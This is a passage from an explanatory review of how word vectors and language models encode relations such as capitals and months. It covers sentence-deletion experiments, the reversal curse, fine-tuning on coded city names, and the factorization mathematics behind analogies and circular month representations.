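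Short captions may explain part of the poor match between image and language networks, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues gave the language models descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Alignment improved at first but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They measured it by listing the distances between all pairs of items in each network and correlating the two lists. By this measure, agreement between image and language networks reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two image networks, although by another measure, CKA, it reached 83 to 92 per cent.

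They conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse categories but arrange the details differently, though their figures are less clear-cut. When they compared distances only among pictures of the same category, agreement rose to 77 to 85 per cent of the level between two image networks, about as high as for distances between category averages. The large drop appears when they rank distances within and between categories together, so part of the disagreement may concern how far apart the categories are relative to the spread within them.

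### What the networks could be converging on

Even a high alignment score would not confirm the proposed cause. Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because their data reflect the same world, but networks may also converge because they share data and training methods. Koepke and colleagues would expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. They also cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, which found that alignment depends on how much information two kinds of data share and how much is unique to each.

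*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but calls the Platonic version of the hypothesis "unmotivated". Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of this convergence as the probability distribution of events in the world. The 2026 paper objects that representations can't converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that they mean a model of the distribution, but the paper argues that they say too little about what such a model would be.

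*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical problem called the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit responds to both cows and green fields because the two usually appear together. Correlations can't show whether the unit represents cows, fields, or a single category that covers both. Two networks trained on similar pictures could both mix cows with fields in the same way and score as perfectly aligned, so their alignment wouldn't show that either represents cows correctly. The paper suggests looking at how networks use their representations in a task.

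The training procedure may also contribute. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes a mathematical result for networks without non-linear functions. Most weight settings that minimise the error leave two such networks unaligned. But training adjusts the weights in finite steps on random samples of the data, and so tends towards settings that give both networks the same arrangement apart from a rotation.

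## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers have tested whether models link Paris to France because many sentences mention both. They change the training text, train again and compare the results. These experiments show that many links still form when the direct mentions are removed. They also show that a fact can appear many times in the training text and the model may still link its two parts in only one direction.

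### Deleting the sentences that mention both words

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos ran the most direct test in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (2020). They started from UMBC, a collection of web text with 3 billion tokens in 132 million sentences, and used 80 per cent of the sentences for training. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal. They then trained new word2vec vectors on the remaining text and ran the standard analogy test on them.

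In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list. For capitals, this also removed sentences that mentioned Lisbon with France or Madrid.

Deleting sentences also removes some occurrences of each word, and a word with few occurrences gets a poor vector. A fall in accuracy could then reflect a shortage of text about Lisbon in general. Chiang and colleagues therefore repeated each test, but for every deleted sentence they added two from the 20 per cent they had set aside, each containing one of the two words. This kept each word about as frequent as before. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 26 relations.

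| Relation | Sentences with a related pair | Full text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Any two words deleted | Any two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 49,248 | 61.7 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| All capitals | 79,060 | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| US city and state | 96,666 | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Male and female words | 450,875 | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
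| Person and occupation (Plato, philosopher) | 10,934 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Opposites (before, after) | 1,648,965 | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |

For common capitals, the vectors kept 86 per cent of their accuracy when the training text had no sentences that paired a capital with its country. Replacing the removed sentences with other text made almost no difference, so a shortage of text did not cause the drop in accuracy for these capitals.

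The row for occupations shows why the control was needed. The harsher deletion removed about a million sentences, and accuracy fell from 45.1 to 12.0 per cent. Replacement brought accuracy back to 34.9 per cent, so about two thirds of the loss came from having too little text about the words. Without the control, the whole loss would have looked like proof that the relation depends on direct mentions.

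For opposites such as "before" and "after", the harsher method, deletion with replacement, raised accuracy. In a second collection of text, Wikipedia, deletion alone raised it from 29.4 to 44.6 per cent. Chiang and colleagues don't explain why, but the results suggest that sentences containing both words can obscure the relation between them.

### Why the losses differ

The small loss for common capitals makes sense if the vectors get most of their information from words that appear near both names, such as "Spanish" for Madrid and Spain. Chiang and colleagues suggest that "Madrid" still acquires features of a busy European city with government buildings, and that these are enough to link it to Spain. They did not test which features are responsible.

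Their deletions also leave some quite direct evidence in place. A sentence that calls Paris "the French capital" survives because it doesn't contain the word "France", even though it states the fact. The experiment therefore tests whether the two names have to share a sentence, which is a narrower question than whether the text has to state the fact.

Accuracy on the full list of capitals fell much further, from 49.4 to 31.3 per cent. This list includes many less prominent places, such as Muscat in Oman, and its words occur about 4,300 times each in the text, compared with 26,000 for the common capitals, by the average that Chiang and colleagues use. Rarer words appear in fewer other sentences that could make up for the deleted ones. But frequency explains little of the variation among individual questions. Within the full list, the loss had a correlation of only −0.13 with word frequency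 and 0.19 with the share of the words' occurrences in which the two words of a pair appeared together.

For some of the questions that the vectors trained on the reduced text got wrong, the right capital still ranked high. Given Australia and Canberra as the example pair and asked about Spain, these vectors ranked Barcelona and Valencia first and Madrid fifth. They still connected Spain with its large cities but no longer picked out the capital. Other capitals fell much further down the ranking. The share of questions with the right capital among the 50 nearest words also fell, from 91.2 to 79.2 per cent.

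Deletion may also create misleading evidence. After the sentences with both Paris and France are gone, the text still mentions Paris with Germany and Italy, but not with France. Word2vec pushes apart the vectors of words that rarely occur together. On Wikipedia, accuracy for all capitals fell from 66.8 to 48.1 per cent when only the true pairs were deleted, but to 51.4 per cent after the harsher deletion, which removed more than three times as many sentences. This would fit with some added harm from deleting only the true pairs. The gap is small, though, and plain deletion in the UMBC text didn't produce it.

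Vectors can often pass the analogy test without regular offsets, so the remaining accuracy is better evidence that each capital's vector stays near its country's than that the offsets stay parallel.

### Erasing the months from one another's company

Months offer a cleaner test, because their circle is a more distinctive shape than a pair. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked with the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia. They didn't edit the text. They counted how often each pair of words occurs within 16 words of each other, changed the resulting table and computed word vectors from it, by a method that closely approximates word2vec. Each entry of the table is

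M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if they occurred together only by chance. M is close to the pointwise mutual information of the two words. If they never occur together, P_ij is 0 and M is −2, its lowest possible value. Karkada and colleagues instead set P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which makes M equal to 0. This avoids a problem with deleting sentences, which can leave the months occurring together less often than they would by chance.

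The change affected 144 of the table's 625 million entries. When each word's vector had 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Karkada and colleagues left out May when they computed the principal components, because "may" is also a common verb. The similarities between the month vectors also came close to the original co-occurrence values, which the altered table no longer contained.

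Other words carry the information. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. A simplified case shows how such words can arrange months that have no direct connection. Suppose each month has four numbers, for how far it attracts or avoids the words "ski", "beach", "blossom" and "harvest":

| Month | ski | beach | blossom | harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
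| January | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| July | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| October | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

January and July have a cosine similarity of −1, as do April and October. Every other pair has a similarity of 0. The four months therefore lie at the corners of a square, with January opposite July, although none of the numbers used to calculate these similarities is itself a comparison between months.

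To check this account on real data, Karkada and colleagues used a much smaller table of only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal helper words, and again erased the connections between months. The months still came out in the right order. When the helper words were instead the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the months no longer did. With 100 seasonal words, the reconstruction was very accurate. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√H, where H is the number of helper words, so using four times as many words roughly halved it.

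They had selected the seasonal words by their similarity to the month vectors, so these words were expected to be informative about months. The test shows that a few such words are enough, and the result for number words shows that the choice of words matters. Words picked at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly. Much of the vocabulary therefore carries a little information about the season, similar to what Barenholtz found for location in static word vectors.

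Whether the circle returns also depends on the length of the vectors. With 1,000 numbers per word, the vectors can't fit every entry in the table, so they keep the patterns that many words share, which the 144 altered entries hardly affect. Vectors of 25,000 numbers could reproduce the whole table, including the erased entries, and the circle would not return.

Karkada and colleagues found a similar circle in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but they did not retrain that model on altered text. It is reasonable to infer from the results with simpler vectors that Gemma's circle would survive the same changes to its training text.

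### Naming a city from distances alone

Retraining a large language model for every deleted relation would cost far too much. Researchers have instead used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of new texts. They can invent a name the model has never seen and control everything it learns about that name.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could work out what a name refers to when no single text reveals it. They gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training texts stated only distances and compass directions between a coded city and known ones, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a few nearby ones would have made the coded city too easy to identify. They also added noise to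 the distances so that the model couldn't match them with memorised figures.

Knowing the coded city's distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually reduces this to two points, and a distance from a third picks one. A reader can therefore identify the city from the text, but only by combining several examples and already knowing where the other cities are.

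The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model of the time, on 25,225 examples each, or 5,045 for each coded city. On new distances of the kind used in training, the models were off by an average of 283 kilometres. The models then answered questions unlike anything in the fine-tuning texts, such as which city City 50337 is, which country it is in and what people commonly eat there. They gave the right answer for a city more often than they gave that same answer when asked about the other coded cities. A model that said "Paris" to everything would not have passed this test.

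Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model they had not fine-tuned, and asked it to answer without writing out any reasoning. It essentially failed. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably identified the city during training rather than working it out for each question.

A possible simple explanation is that treating "City 50337" like "Paris" reduces the model's error on thousands of distance questions at once, and also lets it answer questions about the city's country and food. This is a guess, because the models ran on OpenAI's service, where the researchers could see answers but not internal vectors. Nobody measured whether the vector for the code name had moved towards the one for Paris. The result also depends on what GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and the locations of cities, from text that mentioned Paris and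 France together many times. The experiment therefore shows how a new name can join existing links, but not how those links formed.

The ability was also unreliable. In another of the five tasks, models saw only inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function and then had to define it, which they failed to do for some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks that both attempted. Later experiments extended the finding from facts to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models were fine-tuned always to choose the risky option. The models could then report that they were risky, although the training examples contained only the choices.

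### Facts that work in one direction

Links can form without a direct mention, but in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that even a direct mention is not always enough. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. In one group of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another group of 30 the description always came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be turned round.

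The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same set, so strict marking does not explain the zeros. The result was the same with smaller and larger models, other training settings and a data set of 40,000 examples instead of 3,000. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure concerned what they had stored during training.

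They found a similar gap in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it answered correctly at least once in ten tries for only 33 per cent. This comparison is less conclusive because it used only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the first direction, and because its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private people. Its training text is also unknown, but probably contains far more sentences that begin with Tom Cruise's name than with his mother's.

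If fine-tuning had simply moved the vectors for a name and its description close together, and the model had used that closeness to answer, each should have made the other more likely, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. The results fit better with a one-way mapping from the earlier words to the later ones. Berglund and colleagues measured only answers and probabilities, so this too is an inference about the vectors.

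The training task is part of the cause. A model that predicts the next token is trained to produce "A Journey Through Time" after "Daphne Barrington", but not the reverse. Word2vec does not have this bias because its windows extend to both sides of a word. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. On one of the reversed tasks, GLM was right about 80 per cent of the time and Llama never was. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

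In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each passage forwards and backwards, keeping the words inside names in their normal order. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better than ordinary ones on reversed questions. The researchers also explain that collecting more text doesn't solve the problem because a few facts are very common and most are rare, so even trillions of tokens leave many facts that appear in only one order.

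### Places left out of the training text

Both fine-tuning experiments above concern individual names, but a network that has learned a map should also be able to describe places between the ones it has read about. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* tests this with neighbourhood descriptions from Airbnb listings, such as "five-minute walk from the beach". It uses 226,250 descriptions with coordinates for Los Angeles and 220,183 for London. The researchers divided each city into squares, about half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and just over a kilometre in London. They withheld all the listings in a fifth of the squares and fine-tuned three openly available models to describe a location from its position.

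The researchers gave the models the position in several forms. One was the latitude and longitude as ordinary text. Nearby points can differ in several digits, so their closeness isn't obvious from the text. Another was a list of 144 numbers that changes gradually with location, which they fed into the model instead of a word. The table compares these two forms, using a score for how closely the generated descriptions match the real ones in meaning. Descriptions picked at random score 0.44 in Los Angeles and 0.47 in London.

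| Model | City | Known places, text | Known places, gradual numbers | Withheld squares, text | Withheld squares, gradual numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Los Angeles | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.552 |
| | London | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Los Angeles | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| | London | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Los Angeles | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
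| | London | 0.583 | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

Text coordinates did better for known places in five of the six comparisons, and the gradual numbers did better for withheld squares in all six, though most of the differences were small. The contrast was clearer with a third form of input, an arbitrary number for each square. With only this number, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.559 on known places in Los Angeles but 0.493 in withheld squares, below the 0.521 scored by copying descriptions from the four nearest known listings. The model had learned what belonged to each number, so a new number gave it no information about the square. Good recall of known places is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a map.

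With both text coordinates and gradual numbers, the models did better than copying, so they had learned something about how neighbourhoods vary across a city. But a withheld square usually has known squares around it, and filling a one-kilometre gap is much easier than the test in which Barenholtz left out a whole continent. The models may also have known about Santa Monica and its beach from their original training, which the researchers didn't change.

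The study also reports that the models' internal vectors formed more coherent regions on the map with the gradual numbers than with text. Those numbers already place neighbouring locations close together, so the result is less informative than it sounds. The researchers supplied part of the spatial order that Llama-2 had to learn from text alone.

### What takes the place of a direct mention

The deletions rule out one possible explanation for many links, but they identify the remaining evidence only broadly, as everything else in the text about the words. For the months, the helper words narrow this evidence down. No comparable test has separated the contributions of "Spanish", football clubs and other cities to the link between Madrid and Spain in Chiang and colleagues' vectors.

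Deleting more text would not necessarily show where a link comes from. Researchers could remove the sentences that mention Madrid with "Spanish", then those that mention it with Barcelona, and continue until nothing connects Madrid with Spain. The link would presumably disappear, but the remaining text would contain hardly any information about what Madrid is. At some point, the experiment only confirms that a network can't learn what its data don't contain.

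Shared neighbours also explain why related concepts sit close together much better than they explain the shapes those concepts form, such as why the twelve months form a circle instead of an irregular cluster. Explaining the shapes requires working out mathematically what arrangement the co-occurrence statistics produce.

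## Deriving the links from word statistics

For static word embeddings, researchers can explain mathematically much about the shapes that links take, including the circle of months and the offset that many countries share. Training approximately compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics, and they can calculate what the compressed vectors look like when the table has a simple structure. They still have no comparable proof for language models, where they have only checked that the same shapes appear.

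### Word2vec as compression

The table holds the pointwise mutual information of every pair of words i and j:

PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

P_ij is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words in the text consists of i and j, and P_i and P_j are the two words' shares of the text. Suppose that Paris makes up 1 word in 10,000 and France 1 in 5,000. By chance, they would make up 1 pair in 50 million. If they make up 1 pair in a million, they co-occur 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 50, or 3.9. A PMI of 0 means that two words co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means that they co-occur less often.

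Word2vec never computes this table, but in 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that its training aims at the table's values. The program meets i and j as true neighbours in proportion to P_ij. If it draws k false neighbours for each true one, it meets them as a false pair in proportion to k P_i P_j. Let x be the sum of the products of i's word vector and j's context vector. For this pair, training then increases

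P_ij log σ(x) + k P_i P_j log σ(−x)

This expression is largest when σ(x), the estimated probability that the pair is real, equals the true share P_ij / (P_ij + k P_i P_j). Solving for x gives

x = PMI(i, j) − log k

With five false neighbours, log k is 1.6, so the best value of x for Paris and France is 2.3.

The result is exact only under two conditions that word2vec doesn't meet. First, the program would have to draw false neighbours in proportion to their frequency, but it draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4. Second, every word pair would have to reach its own best value, which generally requires vectors with about as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. A vocabulary of 25,000 words gives 625 million pairs, but two tables with 300 numbers per word hold only 15 million numbers. Word2vec therefore has to approximate the large table of pair values by multiplying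 two small ones, which is called factorization.

Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese worked out in 2025 which parts of the table survive, and Karkada and colleagues review the result in their paper on the months. They replace PMI with the bounded quantity M, which they also used to erase the connections between months. M is close to PMI for weak associations but limits the influence of extreme ones. For a pair that co-occurs 1.5 times as often as chance would give, M is 0.400 and PMI is 0.405, while for a pair at 50 times chance, M is 1.92 and PMI is 3.91. M also stays finite for words that never co-occur, whose PMI is minus infinity.

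In this version, training minimises the sum of the squared differences between M and the products of the word vectors. The solution depends on the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns each word i a number v(i) such that

Σ_j M_ij v(j) = λ v(i)

for every word i, with the same number λ, the eigenvalue, each time. The whole table is the sum of the patterns λ v(i) v(j) over all its eigenvectors, so a large eigenvalue marks a pattern that accounts for much of the table. With d numbers per word, the best approximation keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. The vector for word i is

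w_i = ( √λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), … , √λ_d v_d(i) )

apart from a rotation, which changes no distances or angles. Deriving the shape of a set of word vectors then comes down to finding the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table.

This formula has limits even for word2vec. Products of a single set of vectors can't reproduce patterns with negative eigenvalues, which make up about half of those in the Wikipedia table. Word2vec's two tables can reproduce them, but then the solution is no longer unique, because stretching one table can compensate for shrinking the other. Karkada and colleagues get a unique solution by assuming special starting weights. Levy and Goldberg found that exact factorization did at least as well as word2vec on word-similarity tests but worse on analogies. They suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives some pairs more weight than others.

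### Earlier explanations of analogies

The creators of GloVe had conjectured that analogies come from matching ratios. For capitals, this means that for every word w,

p(w | Paris) / p(w | France) = p(w | Rome) / p(w | Italy)

where p(w | Paris) is the probability of finding w near Paris. If "mayor" is ten times as likely near Paris as near France, it should also be ten times as likely near Rome as near Italy. Taking logarithms gives PMI(Paris, w) − PMI(France, w) = PMI(Rome, w) − PMI(Italy, w). The four words' rows in the PMI table then form an exact parallelogram, and so do any vectors that reproduce the table. It is harder to explain why real text should have matching ratios and why much shorter vectors should preserve the pattern.

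*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), by Arora and colleagues, proposes a model of how text is generated. In the model, a discourse vector represents the current topic and drifts in small random steps. The better a word's vector matches the discourse vector, the more likely the word is to come next, so words with similar vectors tend to occur near each other. Arora and colleagues also assume that the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. From these assumptions they derive an approximate formula that relates the vectors to the probabilities of words occurring together.

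*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) objected that real word2vec vectors generally don't spread evenly, citing measurements by Mimno and Thompson. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) added that an even spread would give the PMI table a set of equal eigenvalues, whereas the real ones vary widely. The 2025 paper also considers it unlikely that words would be positioned in a space of meanings without regard to analogies, since the table's top eigenvectors already separate words by meaning.

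Ethayarajh and colleagues tried to do without Arora's assumptions. They defined a shifted version of PMI,

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and showed that, if the vectors fit the table exactly and meet some further conditions, the squared distance between two words falls in a straight line as their csPMI rises. Two pairs with equal csPMI are therefore equally far apart. According to their theorem, the analogy holds exactly when Paris and France have the same csPMI as Rome and Italy, Paris and Rome have the same csPMI as France and Italy, and all four vectors lie in one plane.

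The plane condition appears in a revised version of the paper. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, had pointed out that equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions, where the shape can twist out of a plane. Even in a plane, the sides can cross. With Paris at (2, 1), France at (2, −1), Rome at (−2, −1) and Italy at (−2, 1), each capital is 2 units from its country, and the capitals are as far from each other as the countries are. These distances meet every condition, but the offsets from capital to country point in opposite directions. Equal csPMI is therefore necessary for an exact analogy under these assumptions, but not sufficient. In real vectors, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance had a magnitude of just over 0.5, so the link is also loose in practice.

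Allen and Hospedales took a different route, through paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" have the same probabilities as the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. They proved that

king = man + royal + error

where the words stand for their vectors. The error has one part for how imperfect the paraphrase is and another for how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other statistically. If adding "royal" also turns "woman" into "queen", the two offsets match except for the errors. Stating the errors explicitly is an advantage over earlier accounts. But as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, Allen and Hospedales gave no systematic evidence that the explanation holds in practice, and Fournier and Dunbar rejected it in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*.

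None of these accounts explains how long the vectors need to be or which analogies should appear first. Korchinski and colleagues wanted a model that would also explain why accuracy rises with vector length and then levels off, why PMI works better than the plain ratio P_ij / (P_i P_j), and why analogies still work when the related pairs are removed from the text.

### Capitals from two attributes

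Their model describes each word by a list of attributes, an idea they took from psychological experiments in which people list the features of things. Each attribute has two values, +1 and −1. Every attribute that two words share multiplies their co-occurrence by 1 + s, and every attribute on which they differ multiplies it by 1 − s, where s is the attribute's strength. The attributes act independently, so

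P_ij / (P_i P_j) = the product of these factors over all attributes

Suppose there are only two nations and two kinds of place, city and country. Nation has a strength of 0.8, and kind of place has a strength of 0.3. The table shows the results for Paris.

| Paris with | Same nation? | Same kind? | Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | Yes | 1.8 × 1.3 = 2.34 | 0.85 |
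| France | Yes | No | 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26 | 0.23 |
| Rome | No | Yes | 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 | −1.35 |
| Italy | No | No | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | −1.97 |

The matching ratios conjectured in the GloVe paper now hold exactly. Paris and France differ only in that one is a city and the other a country, so a word's probability near Paris divided by its probability near France is 1.3/0.7 for any city and 0.7/1.3 for any country. The ratios are the same for Rome and Italy.

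The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. If a and b are two words' values for an attribute, then ab is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, and

log(1 + s ab) = δ + γ ab, with γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)) and δ = ½ log(1 − s²)

For nation, γ is ½ log 9, or 1.10. For kind it is 0.31. The two values of δ add up to −0.56, so the PMI of any two words is

−0.56 + 1.10 × (product of their nation values) + 0.31 × (product of their kind values)

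Paris and France give −0.56 + 1.10 − 0.31 = 0.23, as in the table. The constant is the same for every pair of words. At most it adds the same extra number to every vector, which cancels in any offset. To reproduce the other two terms, each word needs one number for nation and one for kind, of sizes √1.10 = 1.05 and √0.31 = 0.56:

| Word | Nation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| France | 1.05 | −0.56 |
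| Rome | −1.05 | 0.56 |
| Italy | −1.05 | −0.56 |

Paris − France + Italy is (−1.05, 0.56), which is exactly the vector for Rome. Paris and France have a cosine similarity of 0.56. The four vectors form almost the same rectangle as the invented coordinates in the first example, but here the rectangle follows from how often the words occur together.

The nation pattern has an eigenvalue of 4.4 and the kind pattern 1.2, so with one number per word, the factorization would keep only the nation pattern. Paris and France would then have identical vectors. A second number separates them and makes the analogy possible. Each further number adds a weaker distinction, which explains why accuracy on analogies first rises with vector length and why some analogies need longer vectors than others.

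The result still holds when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. The formula for PMI then gains terms that depend on each word separately, but the vectors still contain a fixed contribution for each attribute. Korchinski and colleagues say the result also extends easily to attributes with more than two values. With many nations, each word's vector would be a nation part plus a kind part, and subtracting France from Paris would still remove the nation and leave only the difference in kind.

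### Why the logarithm matters

Without the logarithm, the same four words can fail the analogy. The plain ratio for two words is (1 + 0.8 × nation) × (1 + 0.3 × kind), where "nation" and "kind" again each stand for the product of the two words' values for that attribute. Multiplying this out gives a term for each attribute and also 0.24 × nation × kind. This last term requires another number in each vector, of size √0.24 ≈ 0.49. This number is positive for Paris and Italy, whose two attribute values have the same sign, and negative for France and Rome.

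In this extra direction, Paris − France + Italy gives 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.49 = 1.47, while Rome is at −0.49. The sum now lies 1.96 away from Rome but 1.47 away from Italy, so the nearest word is Italy, which was already in the question. Linzen saw the same kind of failure in real vectors. Short vectors can avoid it, because the mixed pattern has the smallest eigenvalue and drops out first.

With many attributes of different strengths, however, a mixture of two strong attributes can have a larger eigenvalue than a single weak one. The vectors then include the mixture before they include every attribute, and analogies based on the plain ratio get worse as the vectors grow longer. Taking the logarithm removes the mixtures. In a simulation with eight attributes, Korchinski and colleagues got every analogy right once the vectors had at least eight numbers. On Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and a small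 correction to avoid the logarithm of zero, the logarithm did better than the plain ratio, and its accuracy levelled off in long vectors.

Real vocabularies lack words for most combinations of attributes, and real counts are noisy. To test the effect of this, Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, which allow 4,096 words, and kept only 15 per cent of the words. This removed about 98 per cent of the co-occurrence table. They also altered the remaining entries at random. Analogies still worked very well with vectors of 12 or more numbers, but very long vectors did worse because they included patterns that came only from the noise.

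Offsets in real vectors, however, are much less regular than the exact ones in the model. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets for facts about the world were only slightly more consistent for true pairs than for shuffled ones. In the model, Paris and Rome differ from their countries in the same single attribute, but real capitals also differ from their countries in ways of their own. Fashion has more to do with Paris than with France as a whole, and ancient emperors have more to do with Rome than with modern Italy. The model explains why the offsets should share a direction, but it can't predict how much of each offset will be peculiar to the pair.

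### Months, years and states as waves

Two-valued attributes are a poor description of months, which follow one another around the year. Here Karkada and colleagues start from a different property of text. They assume that

P_ij = P_i P_j C(distance between i and j)

so that co-occurrence, compared with chance, depends only on how far apart two words are in time or space. January and February then have the same value as June and July. This is translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount changes nothing. On Wikipedia, the months come close to it.

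Four months are enough to see why symmetry produces a circle. Suppose the entry M is 1 for a month with itself, 0.4 for months three months apart and 0 for months six months apart:

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| April | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| July | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| October | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any table like this are waves. One wave is constant, and subtracting the average vector to find the principal components removes it. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which rise and fall once a year, a quarter of a year apart. Multiplying the January row by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0 = 1, and multiplying the April row by it gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so its eigenvalue is 1. The other wave has the same eigenvalue. Together they place the four months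 at equal distances around a circle with a radius of 0.71.

The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), rises and falls twice a year and has an eigenvalue of only 0.2. It raises January and July by 0.22 and lowers April and October by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen this saddle in three-dimensional plots of language models' month vectors. A two-component plot doesn't show it, because the two once-a-year waves have the largest eigenvalues and take up both components.

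For a general formula, let x run from −1 to 1 over the year, and suppose that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as e^(−distance/σ), adding up the distances both ways round the calendar and over repeated years. The coordinates of a month at position x are then

a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …

With k_n = πn for the wave that repeats n times a year, the amplitudes are

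a_n = √( 2σ / (1 + σ² k_n²) )

apart from a common factor, and strictly only in the limit of many evenly spaced words. If σ is 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the amplitudes are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21 for the first three waves. The faster a wave repeats, the less it contributes.

Years lie along a line rather than a closed loop, because 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the period. The two slowest make an open curve, and the faster ones add ripples to it. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two oscillations at right angles. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in word vectors for the years from 1700 to 2020. The curves have kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years,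 which weakens the symmetry. When they treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates of the year also traced the predicted curves.

The calculation assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has many. Karkada and colleagues show that waves still result if the positive and negative parts of the table each have the symmetry. Their formula correctly gives the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the waves, but usually not the absolute amplitudes.

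American states lie unevenly on a two-dimensional map, so there is no simple formula for their vectors. Karkada and colleagues modelled the co-occurrence of two states as falling exponentially with the distance between their centres, then computed the eigenvectors numerically. The top components vary slowly across the map, as do those of real word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. This comparison is looser than the one for months. The researchers chose the exponential's two constants by eye and describe the agreement as qualitative. They also dropped Gemma's first component, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others.

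### Reading coordinates from waves

A linear probe reads latitude or a date as a straight-line quantity, and it isn't obvious that a sum of waves can provide one. But any such line has a Fourier series, an expression as a sum of waves. For x between −1 and 1,

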